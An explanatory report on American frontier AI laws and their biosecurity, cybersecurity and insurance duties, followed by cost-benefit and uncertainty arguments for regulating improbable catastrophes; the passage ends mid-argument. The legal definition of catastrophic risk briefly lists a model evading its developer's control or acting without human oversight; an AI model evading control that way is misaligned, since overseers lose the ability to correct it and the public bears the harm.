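# Biosecurity, cybersecurity and financial-responsibility requirements for frontier AI developers, and the case for acting on improbable catastrophes

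## The three requirements and the companies they would bind

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that can write software and explain biology might also help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's computers, and American lawmakers have begun to write rules to address that risk. California passed the first such law in September 2025, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress.

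Three duties recur in the debate over these rules. A biosecurity requirement would oblige developers to stop their models from helping anyone make or release a biological weapon. A cybersecurity requirement would oblige them to guard their models against theft and stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. A financial-responsibility requirement would oblige them to show that they could pay for a catastrophe they caused, through insurance, a bond, reserves or a pool shared with other companies.

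### Frontier models and their developers

Training a model means running an enormous number of small calculations that adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Some companies publish the file. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use it or take it back.

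American laws identify frontier models by the amount of calculation used to train them, known as compute. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need nearly four months. Under the law, anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer.

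Lawmakers use the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's sophistication and therefore its risk, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The proxy's appeal is mostly practical. SB 53 directs a state department to review the definitions every year and to favor simple tests that outsiders can verify and that a company can apply to itself before training begins. Compute does well on the last point because a company plans its training run and so knows roughly how many operations it will use long before it knows what the finished model can do.

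A compute threshold alone would put the same burden on a start-up with one very large model as on Google, so lawmakers add a revenue test. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies above the compute threshold still have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, to spare start-ups, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025). The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) records that by September the threshold had risen to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents.

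AI companies spend billions before they earn much, so the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses spending as well as revenue to classify developers. It defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and its top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that earned $200 million last year and has spent $3 billion on its models would escape California's heavier duties but count as large under the federal bill.

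In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). These are outside estimates, and after seven months the number above the American threshold is probably higher. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 would cover all of these models, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

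That power addresses a weakness in fixed thresholds. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. New York's legislature tried to address this concern in the first version of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which also covered certain smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs. The final version dropped that provision. California's legislature acknowledged the problem in SB 53's opening findings but left it to future legislation.

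### What counts as a catastrophe

In SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident that kills nobody can qualify, and the billion dollars is enough without any injuries at all. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

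- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion reflects a major question in biosecurity, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do anyway. Specialists call this uplift.

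The 50-person test is now nearly standard. It appears in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. A draft federal bill by the AI developer Anthropic also uses it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Earlier texts set the threshold at 100 people rather than 50. The lower threshold covers more sudden events, such as a pathogen release that puts 70 people in intensive care. But the earlier texts allowed more harm to be added together. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and New York's first version had no single-incident limit. Suppose a model runs an extortion campaign against hospitals, and 30 patients come to serious harm at each of four hospitals over a year. The July draft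 would count all 120 patients together. The enacted law does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether the whole campaign was one. If not, the law might count 30 patients at each hospital separately, which is below the threshold each time. The 50-person version may well be narrower, then, for a long series of cyberattacks.

### One example of each requirement

The usual example of a biosecurity measure is a filter, which is a second, smaller model that reads each question and answer and blocks those that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A filter is one kind of safeguard, a term for any technical or organisational measure that keeps a model's dangerous abilities from being used.

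"Cybersecurity" has two easily confused meanings here. It can mean protecting the model from theft, for instance by preventing any employee from copying the weights without a colleague's approval. It can also mean protecting everyone else from the model, for instance by watching for customers who use it to break into other people's computers and closing their accounts. A company could do one well and the other badly. SB 53 uses the word in the first sense when it requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. It covers attacks by a model through its definition of catastrophic risk.

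That route is narrow. The July draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted law instead covers attacks with no meaningful human oversight, which seems to leave out a criminal who closely supervises the model's work. The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap by adding cyber weapons to its list of weapons.

The two meanings are connected because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filter or account monitoring. Poor protection of the weights can therefore undo every other safeguard, including the biological ones.

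A financial-responsibility rule might require a developer to hold a $1 billion insurance policy before releasing a frontier model, much as drivers must carry car insurance. Filters and locked-down weights make a catastrophe less likely, while insurance pays the victims if one happens. Insurance can also give the developer a reason to buy a better filter, even where no law requires one, if the insurer charges more for riskier models. That effect depends on whether the insurer can tell a risky model from a safe one.

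### Four forms a duty can take

A law on a subject such as biosecurity can require a company to publish a policy, follow the policy it has published, meet a standard that someone else has set, or pay for harm afterwards. A single safeguard at a hypothetical developer called Tarn illustrates the differences. Tarn has a frontier model, $2 billion in annual revenue and a biology filter that stops 97 of every 100 dangerous requests in testing.

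Under a duty to publish, Tarn can comply by writing on its website that it filters biology questions. It could also comply, more or less, by writing that it has no filter and sees no need for one. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that nothing in California's law stops a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. This is slightly too strong, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements and defines the required document as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That definition gives the state some ground to reject an empty document, but very little to reject a weak one.

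The law can also require a developer to follow the policy it publishes. Suppose Tarn has promised to filter every request, but its engineers switch the filter off for a big corporate customer who complains about delays. Tarn has then broken the law, and under SB 53 it faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish a policy and follow it. The weakness of this approach is that Tarn writes its own policy and can change it if it becomes inconvenient, so long as it posts the new version and a justification within 30 days.

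Under an outside standard, someone other than Tarn decides what its safeguards must achieve. Suppose a regulator decides that a biology filter must stop at least 99 of 100 dangerous requests in an independent test. Tarn's filter fails, even if Tarn has followed its own policy faithfully. Outside standards can also be much vaguer. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and left the courts to decide what was unreasonable. The amended act has no such ban. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for developers' policies.

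There is serious disagreement about whether outside standards are wise yet. John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A 99-in-100 rule could be obsolete within a year, or could reward a filter that does well on the official test and badly elsewhere. The experience of older industries supports the case for outside standards. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found oversight bodies that enforce common standards, set up in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. Those industries change more slowly than AI does, though, so their experience is better evidence that standards are needed than that anyone can write good ones now.

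Under a duty to pay afterwards, nobody inspects Tarn's filter in advance. Someone gets past it and releases a pathogen, 80 people fall seriously ill, and they sue. Under ordinary negligence law, the court would ask whether a careful company would have had a better filter. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so the quality of the filter would not matter. Fines under the state laws go to the state rather than to victims. New York's amended act expressly gives victims no right to sue for a violation, though it does not affect their rights under other laws.

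Legislators can also offer developers protection from liability in exchange for publishing and following a safety protocol. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which a state senator introduced that February, is separate from the law Illinois later passed. The bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and followed it, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Because the bill defines critical harms with the 100-person test, Tarn could meet these conditions and, oddly, still be liable for an incident with 80 victims and modest property damage, but be safe from suit if there were 120 victims. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself bring any immunity.

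Even where victims can sue, they can collect only what the defendant can pay. Tarn could probably compensate 80 people, but an outbreak that harmed 80,000 would bankrupt it and leave most victims with little or nothing. A financial-responsibility requirement is meant to address this by making Tarn arrange the money before it releases the model, while it still has a business to protect.

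## Why a small chance of catastrophe can justify a requirement

Each of the three requirements would make developers spend money every year to guard against events that probably will not happen that year. The best-known defence of this kind of spending comes from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar who published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. His article *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, published by Project Syndicate a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami, gives a short version of the argument. If a tsunami that destructive kills 250,000 people and strikes once a century on average, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year. Posner argued that if countries could substantially reduce that toll at moderate cost, they should. He partly blamed politicians' short terms of office for countries' failure to do so.

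Applied to frontier AI, the argument has five premises:

1. A harm deserves weight according to both its size and its probability.
2. Frontier models could contribute to harms so large that even a small chance of them matters.
3. A requirement would make those harms less likely or less damaging.
4. The requirement would cost less than the expected loss it averts. (Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.)
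5. Developers would not take the same precautions without it.

Few people dispute that the probability and size of a harm both matter, although this principle works less well when the probability is minute or unknown. Economists also have reason to expect developers to take too little precaution, because most of the losses in a catastrophe would fall on other people. The harder questions are how large the harms could be, whether a requirement would reduce them, and what it would cost.

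### Judge Hand's test

A version of this reasoning in American negligence law goes back to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York after two men from a tug had adjusted the lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

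The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He wrote that liability "depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P". He put no numbers into the formula, but noted that the harbour was busy, that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, and that the January days were short. He also considered the burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

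In the original case, the bargee could only have called for help, since he could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. The precaution would have limited the damage, as a plan for shutting down a misused model might.

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, note that the law-and-economics literature honours the case as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence, though they argue that Hand's test differs somewhat from the modern one. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, explains that Hand did not make clear whether to compare the whole cost of precaution with the whole risk, or the cost of each extra precaution with the risk it removes. This ambiguity matters a good deal for regulation, because only the second comparison reliably leads to the right amount of precaution.

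Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has a filter that stops 97 of every 100 dangerous biology requests. Suppose that without a filter its model would carry an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and that the loss falls in proportion to the share of requests stopped. The existing filter reduces the expected loss to $30 million a year. A filter that stopped 99 of every 100 would reduce it to $10 million, so the improvement is worth $20 million a year. If the better filter costs $50 million, Tarn should not have to buy it, even though $50 million is far less than the original $1 billion.

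### A worked example

Government agencies compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025, so $13 million is slightly cautious.

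Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that frontier models contribute to a disaster that kills a million people. At $13 million per death, the loss would be $13 trillion, so the expected loss is $13 billion a year. A rule that cuts the risk by a fifth would reduce the expected loss by $2.6 billion a year. If the rule costs $500 million a year, its expected benefit would be about five times its cost.

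On the same figures, the rule breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,200, where the chance multiplied by a fifth of $13 trillion equals $500 million. The rule would still be worthwhile if the chance were 1 in 3,000, but not if it were 1 in 10,000.

If the catastrophe would kill 50 people instead of a million, the case for the rule fails. The loss is $650 million, so at the same 1-in-1,000 chance the expected loss is $650,000 a year, and cutting it by one-fifth saves $130,000. The rule would cost nearly 4,000 times that. It would break even only if almost four such incidents would otherwise happen each year.

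If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, it would have to kill about 190,000 people for a $500 million rule to be worth its cost. Incidents near the 50-person threshold in SB 53 and similar laws therefore add almost nothing to the case for such a rule. Anyone who thinks that frontier models could never contribute to more than a few hundred deaths should reject the rule on these grounds, though they might still accept a cheap reporting duty.

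Smaller disasters can matter more if they are more frequent. Parson points out that for some risks, mid-sized catastrophes may account for most of the expected loss. A disaster that kills 50,000 people and has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year has the same expected loss of $13 billion a year as the million-death disaster above. Whether AI risks follow that pattern is an empirical question, and the answer affects which safeguards a law should favour.

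The example compares one year's cost with one year's expected loss. Comparing $500 million with the full $13 trillion would be a mistake. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) makes this point about tsunamis. Warning systems and public education easily pass the test. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most cases it fails the test, because people would bear the costs every year while a tsunami comes once a century.

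A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is easy to underestimate because the risk accumulates. Over 50 years, the chance that the disaster happens at least once is about 5%, since the chance of avoiding it every year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 95%. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, makes the same calculation for flooding in New Orleans, where a yearly risk of 0.33% comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

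The example assumes that all million deaths count at the American value. If the victims were spread evenly over the world's population, only about 40,000 would be Americans. A regulator who counted only those deaths would estimate the averted loss at about $104 million a year, well below the rule's cost. The case for a national law aimed at a global disaster may therefore depend on whether the government gives weight to foreigners' lives or can persuade other countries to share the burden.

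### Published estimates

Posner often worked backwards, dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, then asking whether the resulting probability was believable. For bioterrorism, as Parson recounts, he took a worst case of 100 million American deaths and put the loss at $1,000 trillion. The United States was spending roughly $2 billion a year, which would be the right amount if the yearly chance were about two in a million. Posner thought the true chance was much higher, and Parson guessed it was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

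This method can suggest that spending is too low, but it cannot identify which measures are worth funding. Parson objects that the framework is of little use in choosing a response to bioterrorism, where the main options are restrictions on science and civil liberties that are hard to price. Posner did not apply the method to AI. In 2004 he set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would become a real danger only after decades of scientific advance.

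In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley include AI and look at specific measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over a decade. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, an American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one occurred. The average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is therefore about 1% over the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

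Shulman and Thornley propose a package of government measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the costs.

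The arithmetic is sound, but there is little evidence for the 0.1-point figure. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but no one has measured it. Their package also consists largely of public spending on vaccines, protective equipment and the early detection of pathogens. At most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for AI safety and governance, and that money would pay for research and policy work. Their result is good evidence that governments neglect catastrophes, but much weaker evidence that any particular duty on AI developers would be worth its cost.

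They make a more modest case without forecasting unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures cost. Frontier AI has no comparable record for estimating how often catastrophes occur, so a regulator has to rely much more on experiments and expert judgement.

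In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a Covid mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger from AI and the effectiveness of spending against it. In about 65% of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk.

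### People who do not yet exist

The argument does not depend on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. On that view, human extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. None of the five premises mentions those lives. In the worked example, the million people are all alive when the disaster strikes, and humanity survives it.

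Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not rely on the longtermist premise that the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else. A government that accepted this premise should make extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. It might, for instance, cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, which voters would not accept. Their own package doesn't need the premise, because about 80% of the American life-years it would save belong to people already alive, and the benefits to them alone exceed the cost.

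Jones also gives future people no weight in his main results. When he includes a single future generation the size of the present one, the best level of spending under his central assumptions rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Concern for future people therefore strengthens the case, but someone without that concern can still accept it.

### Would a requirement reduce the risk?

Parson notes that if no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however large the danger. Jones's simulations support this, since the best policy in about a third of them was to spend nothing.

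In Jones's model, the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety when the product of three factors is below one: the value of the lives at stake in the avoidable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP; the number of years available; and the share of that risk that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's central assumptions are 0.6 years of GDP, ten years and a share of one half, which give a product of 3. With a 0.1% risk of extinction instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and he would spend nothing. The worked example reaches a more favourable result at a similar-sounding probability because it assumes a much cheaper remedy. In that example, $500 million removes a fifth of the danger, whereas Jones assumes that it takes a full year's GDP to remove half of the avoidable risk.

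The one-fifth cut therefore needs as much scrutiny as the 1-in-1,000 chance. At that chance, the rule has to remove about 4% of the risk to cover its cost. A requirement could remove less than that if lawmakers chose the wrong safeguard. The International AI Safety Report, which a California State Assembly committee quoted in its analysis of SB 53, warns that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. It also warns that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities advance suddenly.

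Another problem is that safeguards overlap. Shulman and Thornley describe an engineered pathogen with a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point. By the same reasoning, a new federal rule is worth less if developers already run good filters voluntarily or under state law.

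A national rule also applies to only some of the world's developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, warns that overly strict rules in the UK could deny its citizens the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risks. This objection is weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, but it still matters because someone an American company refuses to help could download an open-weight model from another country. How much this weakens a rule depends on how far the available substitutes lag behind the models it covers.

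### Compliance costs and lost benefits

The $500 million in the example is a generous allowance for paperwork. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at five to eight, so each would pay about $60 million to $100 million a year. That is roughly the cost of one training run at the law's compute threshold, which is in the high tens of millions of dollars according to *SB 53 FAQs*.

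Reporting alone should cost far less than $500 million. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined a proposed federal rule that would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the work, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low, and one technology executive suggested a cost of up to $815,500 per company. Rinehart also considers such official estimates unreliable. But even the executive's figure comes to about $12 million a year for all 15 companies. Most of a $500 million bill would have to come from the safeguards themselves, such as security staff, outside testing and the computing power to run filters.

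The larger loss could be the progress that a requirement prevents. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, a paper on international law, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks because regulation would delay a technology with extraordinary benefits. In the worked example, the rule gains $2.1 billion a year after costs, the equivalent of about 160 lives. Despite its five-to-one return, slowing medical research enough to cause about 160 more deaths a year would cancel that gain.

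In lecture slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that makes them much richer, and shows that the answer can change greatly if AI also lengthens their lives. Under a common assumption about how satisfaction grows with income, people should accept a 33% risk. If they are more averse to risk, this drops to 2% or less, because extra income adds little to a life that is already comfortable. But if AI also halved death rates, even these cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they would otherwise face a greater danger from cancer and heart disease.

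Jones asks whether to develop the technology at all, but most of the proposed requirements would not stop anyone from doing so. A developer can secure its model's weights and still sell access to the model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* argues that rules about process, such as a duty to register a large model with the government, often have little downside, while limits on how companies may deploy their models call for careful cost-benefit analysis. Tokson (2024) favours early regulation in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, but concedes that it would be unjustified if the benefits it held back were likely to outweigh the harms.

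Such an analysis can be no more reliable than its estimate of the lost benefits, as one of Posner's examples shows. He asked whether a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, was worth a remote chance that it would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case (2009)* criticises him for using a benefit figure of $250 million a year, which he said he had "plucked" out of the air. On his numbers, the accelerator was a net loss of $100 million. Parson shows that with benefits of $200 million it would not have been worth building even if it posed no danger, and that with a lower published estimate of the danger, its benefits would have easily exceeded its costs.

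When the benefits are this uncertain, lawmakers can at least compare ways of achieving the same reduction in risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* attributes this approach to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asks regulators facing a possible catastrophe to choose the least costly way to achieve their goals. A filter that blocks a narrow set of dangerous biology answers would then be preferable to a ban on releasing the model, if the two were equally effective.

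### Other uses of the money and new dangers

A rule can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor way to save lives. The rule in the example prevents 200 expected deaths a year at $2.5 million each, well below $13 million, but a programme that saved lives for $1 million each would do more good with the same money. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved on their cautious assumption and $440,000 on their preferred one. Its vaccines and detection systems would also help against natural epidemics and attacks carried out without AI.

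Legislators rarely have to choose between AI safeguards and vaccines, however. Developers pay for their own safeguards, so blocking the rule would not free that money for vaccines. The two do compete for officials' attention. Posner observed in his Project Syndicate article that officials have so much to deal with that they ignore any risk below a certain threshold. A long fight over AI rules could leave them less time for biodefence.

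Some rules would also create dangers of their own. A biology filter might refuse to help a vaccine researcher, and a limit on hacking abilities might hamper people who look for security flaws to fix them. Strict rules could send customers to developers with weaker safeguards. In the longer term, a rule that slowed growth might prolong a dangerous period. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be advanced enough to face grave risks but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed to reduce them. If so, faster growth might shorten that period.

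These effects belong in the same calculation as the benefits. In the example, the rule lowers the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 5,000. If it also raised the chance of an equally deadly disaster through some other route by about 1 in 6,200, it would have no net benefit. Lawmakers can reduce some of the danger, for instance by letting vetted vaccine researchers and security teams use model abilities that are withheld from everyone else, but that would not stop customers from leaving for a less careful developer.

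## When the probability is unknown or minute

Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe involving frontier AI, and the 1-in-1,000 chance in the worked example was an assumption. Some critics conclude that governments should not base policy on such figures. Others worry that even a minute probability of a vast enough harm could outweigh every ordinary concern.

The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the odds, as a casino does. Under uncertainty, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them, as when a company wonders whether a foreign government will seize its factory. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI presents a deeper problem, because analysts cannot even list everything that might go wrong. A regulator of new medicines, by contrast,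 knows what liver damage looks like and how to test for it.

### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide governments. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Car insurers count similar past events, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The third way is personal judgement, but people's judgements about this risk differ enormously.

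Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament from late 2022, before today's frontier models existed. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with training and a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. Participants argued for months, with cash incentives for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

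Track records also cannot show which forecasters to trust about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. They calculate that under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

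Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson, replying in September 2024, says that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He also thinks that forecasters have more to go on than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Forecasters can break the danger into parts, such as whether anyone will build AI with superhuman abilities, whether it will pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and whether it would then wipe people out. Each part has some precedent, including the many species that humans have driven to extinction, so forecasters can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

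Multiplying the probabilities of the three parts makes the reasoning easier to inspect but does little to narrow the answer. If each probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson makes a good case that the estimates are more than pure invention, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can defend a precise one.

The uncertainty also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but a reader commented on the essay that they cannot be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Requiring developers to guard model weights might qualify, since it would also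 protect their trade secrets.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a stronger justification when a rule restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The three requirements do the first two but not the third, since legislatures would adopt them in the ordinary way. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in defences that work whatever the source of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. But they think people on both sides of the debate can support some measures, including transparency and auditing.

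### Choosing without probabilities

A regulator who cannot estimate the odds of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to impose requirements, because leaving developers alone is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares such a regulator to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and rough expert judgement was the best evidence available.

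Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome without a safeguard is a pandemic and the worst outcome with it is slower economic growth, maximin favours the safeguard regardless of the probabilities. Few safeguards eliminate a danger, however. A filter that makes an AI-assisted pandemic less likely still leaves a pandemic as the worst outcome, so strict maximin gives no reason to prefer the filter. Tokson also limits his advice to "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe, and a regulator needs at least a rough probability to know which risks those are.

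Maximin is related to the precautionary principle, which in its strong forms requires governments to prevent a possible harm even without proof that it will occur. Cass Sunstein has criticised the strong forms for forbidding every option. For example, a ban on nuclear power prevents meltdowns but may lead a country to burn more coal, which also kills people, so the principle seems to prohibit both allowing reactors and banning them. It would also seem to prohibit both using and omitting a biology filter that turns away vaccine researchers.

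Sunstein proposed a narrower version, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which he developed in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under this principle, regulators who can estimate probabilities should weigh the expected loss, as Posner does, but may spend somewhat more than that to avoid a catastrophe, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. If they cannot assign probabilities, they may guard against the worst case, but only after considering the precaution's cost and the dangers it creates.

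This version avoids paralysis because it requires comparing the dangers on each side, and it supports a narrow filter more strongly than a ban on frontier models. The comparison still depends on judgement, and people who disagree about the size of the danger will often disagree about what the principle implies.

### The dismal theorem

Uncertainty can make an expected loss larger. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under some assumptions it makes the loss infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. The argument has five steps:

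1. Let C be consumption in about two centuries as a multiple of today's, after subtracting the damage from climate change. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
2. Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known spread. Extreme falls in consumption then become improbable faster than an extra unit becomes valuable, so the expected value of an extra unit is finite.
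3. In reality nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which cannot rule out a spread much wider than the past suggests.
4. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a curve with a "fat tail", on which the probability of an extreme fall shrinks much more slowly.
5. The value of an extra unit now grows faster than the probability shrinks, so its expected value is infinite.

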